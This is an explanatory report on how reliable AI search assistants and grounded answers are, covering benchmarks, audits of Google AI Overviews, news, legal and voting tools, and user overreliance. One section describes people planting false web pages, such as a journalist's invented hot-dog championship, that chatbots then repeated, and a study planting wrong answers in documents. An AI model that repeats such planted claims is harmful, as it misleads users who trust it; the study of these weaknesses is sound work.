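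A model that searches well may still stray from a document it has been given. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth on search but scored only 36.2% on staying faithful to a given document. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best document score, though it ranked thirteenth on search. A ranking based on web search would be little help to a company choosing a model to answer questions from its own manuals.

Google built this benchmark and a Google model leads it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* discusses this conflict of interest and notes some safeguards, including a private set of questions that developers can't train on.

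### Guessing without search

Newer and stronger models still guess when they have to answer from memory. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The definition of the hallucination rate comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

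hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

When GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't give the correct answer at its highest effort setting, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Some models guess much less often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

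A rate of 59% doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong, because the formula leaves out every question the model got right. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. Together, the published figures imply roughly these results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted |
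|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

When Fable 5.2 fails to answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time, yet it has the highest net score of any model. It gives 31 more correct answers per 100 questions than Argon, and 10 more wrong ones. For a user who accepts every answer, Fable is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. A wrong answer about a drug dose may be that harmful, but one in a pub quiz probably isn't.

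A model that knows very little can also have a low rate, and one that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has a rate of 8%, among the lowest on the leaderboard.

Developers' own hallucination rates can differ greatly from benchmark results. According to Fortune (2026), the first archived copy of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, but about three hours later the figure was 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance, and it later changed the figure again. The same model's rate on AA-Omniscience was 50%.

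Models seem to guess most about things that are real but obscure. In a separate experiment without citations, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about little-known or invented things. Models often declined to answer questions about an artwork or research paper that didn't exist, but were more likely to make something up about a real painting from a local gallery or a real paper with fewer than 50 citations. The researchers suspect that an obscure work leaves some traces in the training data, which give the model a small chance of guessing right.

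A search could answer many of these questions, but an assistant that decides when to search may skip it because the name of the painting or paper looks familiar.

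## Why do answers with sources still go wrong?

About 30% of the cited claims that Claude Opus 4.5 made on HalluHard failed the check, even when the model could search. Such a failure can come from the search results, how the model uses them, or the link it attaches. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately.

### Unhelpful and conflicting search results

In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) say that most tests of search use short questions that the top results answer directly. They wrote 254 questions for which Google tends to return either no correct answer or a mix of correct and misleading ones. Each question has a single answer that at least one web page supports. They kept a question in the hardest set, which has 111, only if GPT-4.1 and several other models failed it on every one of 10 to 15 attempts.

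Search results made one strong model much worse at these questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of the 254 questions correctly from memory, but only 11.0% with Google results pasted into its prompt. Its score fell by 17.7 points on questions about facts that never change and rose by 1.6 points on those about facts that change within a year. Presumably R1 had learned many of the older facts in training, so the results added little useful information and many wrong alternatives.

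The way a model searches also matters. Pasting in search results barely changed GPT-4.1's figure, from 15.0% to 14.6%, while ChatGPT's built-in search raised it to 20.5%.

Models often answer incorrectly even when they are given the right pages. When Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only pages that contained the evidence, it answered 48.0% of the questions correctly. Some questions require counting items, reading a chart or telling two similar events apart. Adding misleading pages lowers accuracy, especially for weaker models. GPT-4o mini answered 24.0% of the questions correctly when the right page came first and 12 misleading ones followed, but 3.9% when 30 followed. With the same change, GPT-4.1 mini fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

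People find the questions hard too. Five researchers with Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, and the best of them scored 64%. OpenAI's o3 scored 28%. Because the questions were chosen to make models fail, we can't use these scores to estimate how often search fails on everyday questions.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

A passage can be on the right topic without answering the question. In an example from *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), the question is which famous laboratory housed the room that the 404 "Page Not Found" error is supposedly named after. A passage explaining that typos and deleted pages can cause the error is relevant but doesn't help answer the question, while one that places room 404 at CERN is enough to answer it.

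*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. The second passage meets this definition. The information doesn't have to be true, so the CERN passage would be sufficient even if the story about the room were a legend. A judge model applied the definition to 115 examples and agreed with human labels on 93% of them.

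A model should abstain when neither the retrieved documents nor its own knowledge is enough to answer the question. Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is welcome, since documents often supply the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrong without documents and 66.1% wrong when the documents didn't contain enough information. They suggest that any added text makes a model more confident.

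Making a model abstain whenever its context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, because the larger models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the passages supplied part of the answer and the model filled in the rest from its training. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the judge's assessment of whether the context was sufficient with the model's own confidence. This raised accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer by 2% to 10%.

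Newer evidence points against the idea that documents discourage abstention. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The models could search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, but 300 of the 1,000 questions were about features documented only after that date.

| | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
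|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search more than tripled the rate of correct abstention. The kind of question may explain the difference from the earlier result. Someone who asks about copper horse armour gets passages that list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, so it is easy to see that copper is missing. Joren and colleagues used general-knowledge questions, where a model can easily fill a gap with a plausible answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) fits this explanation. Most models abstained when a passage was incomplete, but they often invented an answer if the question was ambiguous and general knowledge seemed to cover it.

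Even after one search, models failed to abstain on more than 40% of the unanswerable questions. Some replied that the thing in the question did not exist. For example, Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore give 0 armour points, but the armour does exist and gives 4.

In DeclineCraft, more searching made abstention worse and barely improved accuracy. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Google, however, sells a system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* describes a question about a project's server that requires a second search, because one document gives only the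 server's ID and another gives its specifications. In DeclineCraft, the first search had already found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so later searches had little left to find.

A system can also abstain too often. In *MuninAI* (2026), which tested models on questions about research papers, Qwen3.6 gave no answer to 74.9% of questions when it received five retrieved abstracts and to 22.6% when it received none. If the search had missed the relevant paper, the model relied only on the abstracts and didn't try to answer from memory. Training a model to abstain can cause the same problem. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained this way, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

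### When a wrong passage replaces a right answer

Abstention offers little protection against a passage that gives a clear but false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and mixed the altered passage with four that contained no answer. Telling small models to abstain did not work in this test. An altered passage looks like any other, so a model can detect the error only if it could answer correctly without the passage.

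Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, looked at what happens when it does know. They first asked 15 systems questions without documents and noted which ones each system got right. Then they supplied documents in which they had changed one statement to support a particular wrong answer. When the correct answer to one question was *Tomb Raider*, for instance, the altered passage gave *Uncharted*. From the results they calculated a misleading rate:

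misleading rate = answers that switch to the planted one ÷ questions answered correctly without documents

A model that gets 800 questions right from memory and switches to the planted answer on 160 of them has a misleading rate of 20%. Questions it got wrong from memory don't count, and neither do switches to a different wrong answer.

Every system worked under two instructions. One made the documents the primary source of truth and told the model to answer from them "even if the documents appear mistaken". The other allowed the model to use the documents but to prefer its own knowledge if they conflicted with well-known facts. The documents-first instruction raised the average misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. These are the averages for one set, TriviaQA:

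| Systems | Documents first | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial models | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four models trained as search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% |

As expected, the models switched answers more often when told to follow mistaken documents, but they also switched often when allowed to disagree. On US medical licensing exam questions they had answered correctly, the commercial models switched 24.0% of the time when told to follow the documents and 11.1% when allowed to disagree. The search agents had the highest rates, but Zhou and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agents' training.

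On TriviaQA with unaltered documents, the two instructions produced almost the same accuracy, so telling models to put documents first had no visible benefit. In a separate test of two small models on 500 questions, the documents-first instruction increased harmful switches by 14.0 and 9.7 points. It did not clearly increase the number of wrong answers that good documents corrected, although the results don't rule out a gain.

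The point of grounding is for a model to follow the documents rather than rely on its own knowledge. The system of Lewis and colleagues could name new office-holders from a newer copy of Wikipedia because its answers followed the text. A model that relied on its own knowledge might have kept naming the old ones. An instruction that helps a model reject a false passage also makes it more likely to reject a true one that contradicts its outdated knowledge.

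Trivia questions mostly concern settled facts, which favours relying on the model's memory. A shop that changed its prices last week is better off telling the model to put the documents first, as long as someone keeps the price list correct. The choice is harder for a public search assistant, because it gets questions about both old and new facts and uses pages nobody has checked.

Zhou and colleagues switched off live search and wrote the false statements themselves, so the misleading rate measures how a model reacts to a false passage, not how often users will meet one.

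### Links to pages that don't exist

A model that has read the right page may still give the wrong link for it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 gave in answers to research questions. If a link didn't work, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and counted the link as dead if they found one and as invented if they didn't. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" links may have belonged to real pages that it never saved.

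By this definition, two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But the two agents were very different:

| System | Links per question | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent | 113.1 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 41.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% |

Gemini's agent produced almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the combined figure mostly reflects its performance. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than six of the eight search models did. A typical report from Gemini's agent contained about 15 invented links, compared with one or two in a typical report from OpenAI's.

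A model may write a link token by token, like the rest of its answer, so it can invent a web address. Rao and colleagues suggest that Gemini's agent blended patterns from pages it had read, and that OpenAI's may have been limited to addresses it had visited. They couldn't confirm either explanation without access to the systems.

Software can remove most of these errors. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of a paywall or a site that blocks automated visitors. It also helps only if the model acts on the results. The much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds.

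A link that passes this test may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Most of the remaining failures on HalluHard were of this kind.

### Mistakes that carry over

A chatbot can repeat its own mistakes because it usually receives the earlier conversation, including its own answers, along with each new question. Suppose the town's assistant has told a visitor, based on the old leaflet, that the museum closes at 5 pm. The visitor then asks whether there is time for a visit if their train arrives at 4. The assistant may take the closing time from its previous answer and search only for the walk from the station. The second answer then repeats the mistake without a citation that would let anyone trace it. HalluHard's conversations showed this kind of repetition.

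Text that comes before a question can also affect what the search returns. Each DeclineCraft question begins with a sentence or two about what the player is doing, such as riding a horse across the plains. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage related to that background but not to the missing fact. When Thakur and colleagues removed the background, all ten models they tested correctly declined to answer more often. A long conversation probably has a similar effect, since it gives the search many more old topics to match.

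Research agents face the same problem within a single task, because each search builds on the last. Rao and colleagues suspect that errors compounding over many steps contributed to the high rate of invented links from Gemini's agent, but they did not test this.

### Pages written for AI search

The open web also contains false passages like those in RAG-Stress, and people put some of them there on purpose. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that named him the top hot-dog-eating technology journalist. He made up a championship in South Dakota and some of his rivals. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, but Claude did not repeat it.

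Germain's topic was an easy target, because presumably no other page ranked journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a more systematic test. Researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week, but most of the other topics they planted did not catch on.

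People who manipulate these answers usually do it for money. Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that a mention by Google or ChatGPT can send a lot of visitors to a product. He recalls a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first.

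Chatbots can send shoppers to fraudulent sites. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands and checked the answers for sites that impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knock-offs. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it.

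Citation checks don't catch planted pages like Germain's, because his article does support the claim that he is a champion. A reader who opens the link might notice that he wrote the article himself.

### What better models can fix

Stronger models handle difficult search results much better. On the 254 SealQA questions, with ChatGPT's own search, GPT-4.1 scored 20.5%, o3 32.7% and GPT-5 63.8%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions. Letting a model reason for longer helped less reliably. On the hardest questions, o3 scored 11.7% at low reasoning effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high.

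Progress on abstention is less certain. In DeclineCraft, larger models gave more accurate answers, but neither size nor release date was significantly linked to correct abstention. A company that waits for the next model may get one that answers more accurately but is no better at abstaining when its documents don't contain enough information.

How a model responds to false passages depends partly on the model and partly on its instructions. On TriviaQA, GPT-5.6 had a misleading rate of 8.3% when it could prefer its own knowledge and 20.3% when it had to put documents first. Operators can already choose between these instructions, but the right choice depends on how reliable and recent the documents are.

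Changing the model doesn't stop pages from disappearing or people from planting false ones. Link checks deal with most broken addresses, and a better model may also learn to discount a page in which a journalist gives himself a title. But if a planted page is plausible and no other web page covers the subject, the model has nothing to check it against.

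## How reliable are the search assistants people use?

In February 2026, Google's AI Overviews answered 91% of a large set of factual questions correctly, but many of the correct answers included claims that the linked pages did not support. This result comes from an audit, in which outsiders ask a finished product questions and grade what it shows. An audit tests the search engine, the model, its instructions and the links together, so it reflects what users see better than a benchmark does. But auditors can't see inside the product, so they often can't tell which part caused an error.

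### Google's AI Overviews on hard factual questions

The AI company Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times, using 4,326 questions from SimpleQA. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the procedure. Software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages the overview linked to. GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer. Oumi's own judge model, HallOumi++, then checked each claim in the overview against the linked passages.

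Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, which reprints the Times report. Some overviews were wrong even though the system had found the right page. One linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction.

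While accuracy rose, support fell. The Times reported that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February. On that reading, the number of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 in 100 (85 × 0.63) to about 40 (91 × 0.44). But Webb's breakdown shows that the two percentages are shares of all answers, not only of correct ones. They also come from just 158 questions, those for which Oumi had reliably collected the overview and its sources in both rounds:

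| Answers to the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, but at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The fall is 14 points on either reading, but with so few questions the true fall could be anything from a few points to about 25.

Oumi had a larger sample for Gemini 3 alone. Of 1,609 overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but contained an unsupported claim, and 9% were incorrect. The unsupported claim was sometimes an extra detail rather than the answer. For example, an overview that gave the right year for a museum's opening but added an unsupported detail about the building would be counted in the 52%. Oumi didn't check whether such details were true.

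### Google's objections

Google replied that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) quotes another complaint, that the study used one AI to grade another.

Wrong reference answers probably explain only part of the 9% error rate, since OpenAI, which created SimpleQA, estimated the benchmark's own error rate at about 3%. Webb adds that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on the original.

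The complaint about the judge is harder to dismiss. Oumi had people check HallOumi's verdicts on 25 correct overviews, a small sample for a claim about thousands of verdicts. They found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi also sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so it benefits from the attention.

Google is right that the questions are unusual. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed in a pre-screening, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The 9% error rate therefore doesn't apply to everyday searches. The widely repeated estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour doesn't hold either, because it multiplies the error rate on these hard trivia questions by the total number of Google searches, as if each one returned an overview.

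### Google's AI Overviews on trending searches

To test AI Overviews on real searches, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) collected trending queries in 19 categories from Google Trends. They submitted 55,393 of them between 13 March and 21 April 2026, each from a fresh browser in the United States. Google returned an overview for only 13.7% of these queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

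A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each with the full text of the pages that the overview cited:

| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The pages support the claim | 89.0% |
| No page addresses the claim | 7.0% |
| A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| The pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |

Overall, 11.0% of claims were unsupported, and 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page. In one case, an overview stated that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Health claims were supported most often, at 94.8%.

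The true rate of unsupported claims may be well below 11%. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which account for about 14% of the citations. More than half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all those claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Cited pages with weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the software saved them. In the climate category, which is mostly weather, fewer than half of the claims were counted as supported.

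Two human annotators checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with two, both times because the judge had been too lenient. The software that extracted the claims missed about one in six of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews, so the audit did not measure how well the sources supported those facts.

Xu and colleagues also report that a source's quality is largely independent of whether it supports the claims attributed to it, although they don't give a correlation. For example, an overview may attribute a fact to a respected newspaper's article that doesn't mention it. If Xu and colleagues are right, Google could cite more reputable sites without making its overviews more faithful to them.

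### Why the two audits differ

The Times report's 56% and the 11% from Xu and colleagues seem to describe different products, but much of the gap comes from what each figure counts. Oumi's 56% is the share of answers with any unsupported claim, while the 11% is a share of claims. Both audits published enough to compare them on each basis:

| | Oumi, Gemini 3 | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Obscure facts from SimpleQA | Trending searches |
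| Average claims per overview | 3 | 13 |
| Text used to check a claim | The linked passages | The full text of the cited pages |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 39% (correct answers only) | 42% |

The audits found nearly the same failure rate per overview. This is partly a coincidence, since the overviews in Oumi's audit had a higher failure rate per claim but made far fewer claims. A user who wants one fact will care more about whether the claim that answers the question passes than whether all 13 do.

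Oumi's failure rate per claim is still three times as high, probably in part because the questions differ. Trending searches are often about events that many pages have just covered, such as a football match or the Oscars, while the answer to a SimpleQA question may appear on only a few pages.

Oumi also used a stricter standard of support than Xu and colleagues. Most links in AI Overviews point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi checked claims against those passages alone. A claim failed if its evidence was elsewhere on the page, whereas Xu and colleagues would have passed it because they searched the whole page. They also passed claims that a page supported only in broader or less precise terms, which made up 4.4% of the total. Oumi's standard is closer to what a reader experiences when they click a link and read only the highlighted text. Nobody has applied both standards to the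 same overviews, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the questions and how much from the standard.

Both audits describe products that keep changing. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same query on different days, only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text, and 0.24% cited the same set of pages. Both audits also predate Gemini 3.5, which Google launched in May 2026.

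### News

An early test of news searches measured only whether assistants could identify an article. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports that the tools rarely declined when they couldn't answer accurately, and that some invented links. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee correct citations.

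The Tow Center used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the top three results. This gives the test a baseline that most audits lack. It can show that the tools failed at something a search engine could do, but because the selection guarantees that Google does well, it can't show how often a search engine would fail on random excerpts. The products tested, such as Grok-2, are now several generations old.

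Later in 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers from four assistants for a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. They had collected the answers in June and July by asking questions about the news, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" DW (2025) reports that the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

Forty-five percent of the responses had a significant issue, which a BBC/EBU toolkit defines as something that could materially mislead the user. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31% of responses had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% contained invented details or outdated information. A true answer with a misleading attribution could therefore count towards the 45%.

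Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming all four gave about the same number of responses.

These results are more than a year old. EBU (2025) said the broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but they do not appear to have published a repeat in 2026.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer chatbots over two weeks in February with 2,100 questions based on same-day reports from six regional BBC services, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. The best systems correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about events reported hours earlier. Their accuracy was 11% to 13% lower when they had to answer in their own words, as they do for real users.

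Three months later, the company Forum AI reported a far worse result in *Introducing NewsBench*, where a question about the US midterm elections had a 90% chance of getting a flawed answer from a leading chatbot. Both results can be true, because Forum AI counted political bias and poor choice of sources as flaws, along with factual errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, which is still far more than Suzgun and colleagues' results would suggest. An open question about an election invites a long answer with many facts, any of which can be wrong, while a multiple-choice question tests only one.

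### Legal research tools

Companies that sell AI tools to lawyers ground them in their own databases of cases and statutes, which should be better than documents on the open web. In *Hallucination-free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. They counted a response as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. The products did better than GPT-4 without documents, but the study didn't test lawyers on the same questions.

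Magesh and colleagues tested 2024 versions of specialist legal tools, and the best newer comparison is indirect. On HalluHard's legal questions, about a third of the cited claims from two general models with web search failed the check. That is a share of claims rather than answers, and neither model was a legal product, so the comparison can't show whether specialist tools have improved or whether they are now better than a general assistant.

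### Voting

Voting rules differ between US states and change between elections, so an assistant can easily find an official page that is out of date. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states in June 2026. The models had web search enabled and were the defaults that people get without paying. Analysts compared the responses with answers they had compiled from official sources.

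Of the English responses, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% got the main point right but left out something important, such as a deadline. The remaining 12% were outdated or wrong and could have seriously misled a voter. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, mostly because answers left out more.

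Many errors came from rules that had recently changed. For example, Arizona voters whose signature on a postal ballot didn't match the one on file had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the mismatch. All the models except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old limit of five business days.

Models also left out details when the question was broad. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but a ballot without one can still count if the signature matches. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. But voters who don't know about the rule are unlikely to ask about it, and only 4 of 36 responses to more general questions about postal voting mentioned the check.

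Responses without citations were much worse. Only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model probably hadn't searched in these cases. That would be the failure to search described earlier, although the models that skipped the search may also have been weaker in other ways. Among responses with citations, citing more sources didn't seem to help. GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources of the six models (867) and Gemini the most (2,648), yet these two were the most accurate.

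The ten states are not typical, because the researchers chose them partly for recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversies. They asked each question once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the public apps. Some products have since changed. In October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now draws on voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials.

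Another audit, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), found error rates of 6.9% for Google's AI answers and 8.2% for ChatGPT in autumn 2025, and 0% for both in January and February 2026. Its questions were simpler, such as when the primary election is and how to register. The questions and the number of states changed between rounds, so the fall in error rates isn't a reliable measure of progress.

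During the second round, Google also began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contained no statements that could be wrong. ChatGPT still gave written answers, but when asked who was running for governor, it left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time. States United counted those answers as incomplete, not inaccurate.

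Assistants did better when a question contained a false claim. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions about election fraud and similar controversies, and the models refuted the claim in 91% of English responses. In August, NPR and the company NewsGuard tested assistants with 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), but some AI summaries in search engines called for more caution. Journalists and fact-checkers have often already covered prominent false claims, so a search can find a correction. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for new or local rumours.

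### Compared with an ordinary search

Most of these audits don't show whether people would have found better information without the assistant. The Decoder makes this point about Oumi's analysis, which had no group of people answering the same questions from ordinary search results. The EBU and BBC journalists didn't grade answers written by people, and neither voting audit put its questions to election office staff. A 9% error rate could be better or worse than that of a hurried person using ordinary search results.

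Xu and colleagues made a partial comparison between the sources that overviews cite and the ordinary results on the same page, using existing credibility ratings for websites that run from 0 to 1. The cited sites averaged 0.73. All first-page results averaged 0.61, largely because half of the ordinary results came from social media and similar sites. But many people look only at the top of the page, and the first three results scored 0.75, against 0.74 for the overview's sources. The ratings covered only 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the first-page results. They also apply to whole websites, so they can't show whether a particular page gave the right answer.

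In a more direct comparison, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues increased their knowledge about as much as people who used a search engine.

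## Do people do better with grounded answers?

People who use AI search usually finish sooner than people who use an ordinary search engine, and their answers are about as accurate when the AI is right. Many of them accept the AI's mistake when it is wrong.

In AISI's trial on political issues, chatbots saved people little time. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two issues each, such as immigration or climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). Before and after their research, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about the issues. Both groups' ratings became more accurate by similar amounts. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, and search engine users took 19.8.

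The trial doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, because its margin of error was wider than the difference the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. It also compared search with chatbots in general, not with grounded answers. The models' training data will also have included a lot of text about these issues.

### When the AI is wrong

In an early experiment, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues found a larger time saving and a serious risk. For *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), they had 90 people choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, using either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Over five pairs, people with the AI tool averaged 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for search engine users. On the first four pairs, which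 were routine, the two groups chose correctly about equally often (95% with the AI tool and 92% with the search engine).

The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the tool often got it wrong, giving the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On this pair, 93% of the search engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI tool users. Thirty of the 51 people with the tool asked it a single question, and all 30 followed the answer they got, which was wrong for 23 of them. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all received correct figures and chose the right car.

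That tool answered from parametric memory. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested an assistant that had access to the sources. They asked 917 people questions about videos on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant that had processed them. For some of those with an assistant, the researchers switched it in the last of three rounds to giving plausible wrong answers. These are the shares of correct answers for videos of one to five minutes:

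| | Watched the relevant part | Didn't watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Accurate assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Misleading assistant | About 81% | About 20% |

With an accurate assistant, people who skipped the relevant part of the video did about as well as people who watched it without help. The assistant also cut the time they needed by about a quarter. But when it misled them, 60% of the answers came from people who hadn't watched the relevant part, and most of those answers were wrong. People asked the assistant and then checked the video for only 13.8% of answers, up from 9.9% when the assistant was accurate.

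Participants chose whether to watch, so the people in the two columns may differ in other ways. The assistant in the experiment was also wrong almost every time after two reliable rounds, whereas a real assistant's errors are scattered among its correct answers. The experiment shows how much a wrong answer can hurt users, but not how often they will get one.

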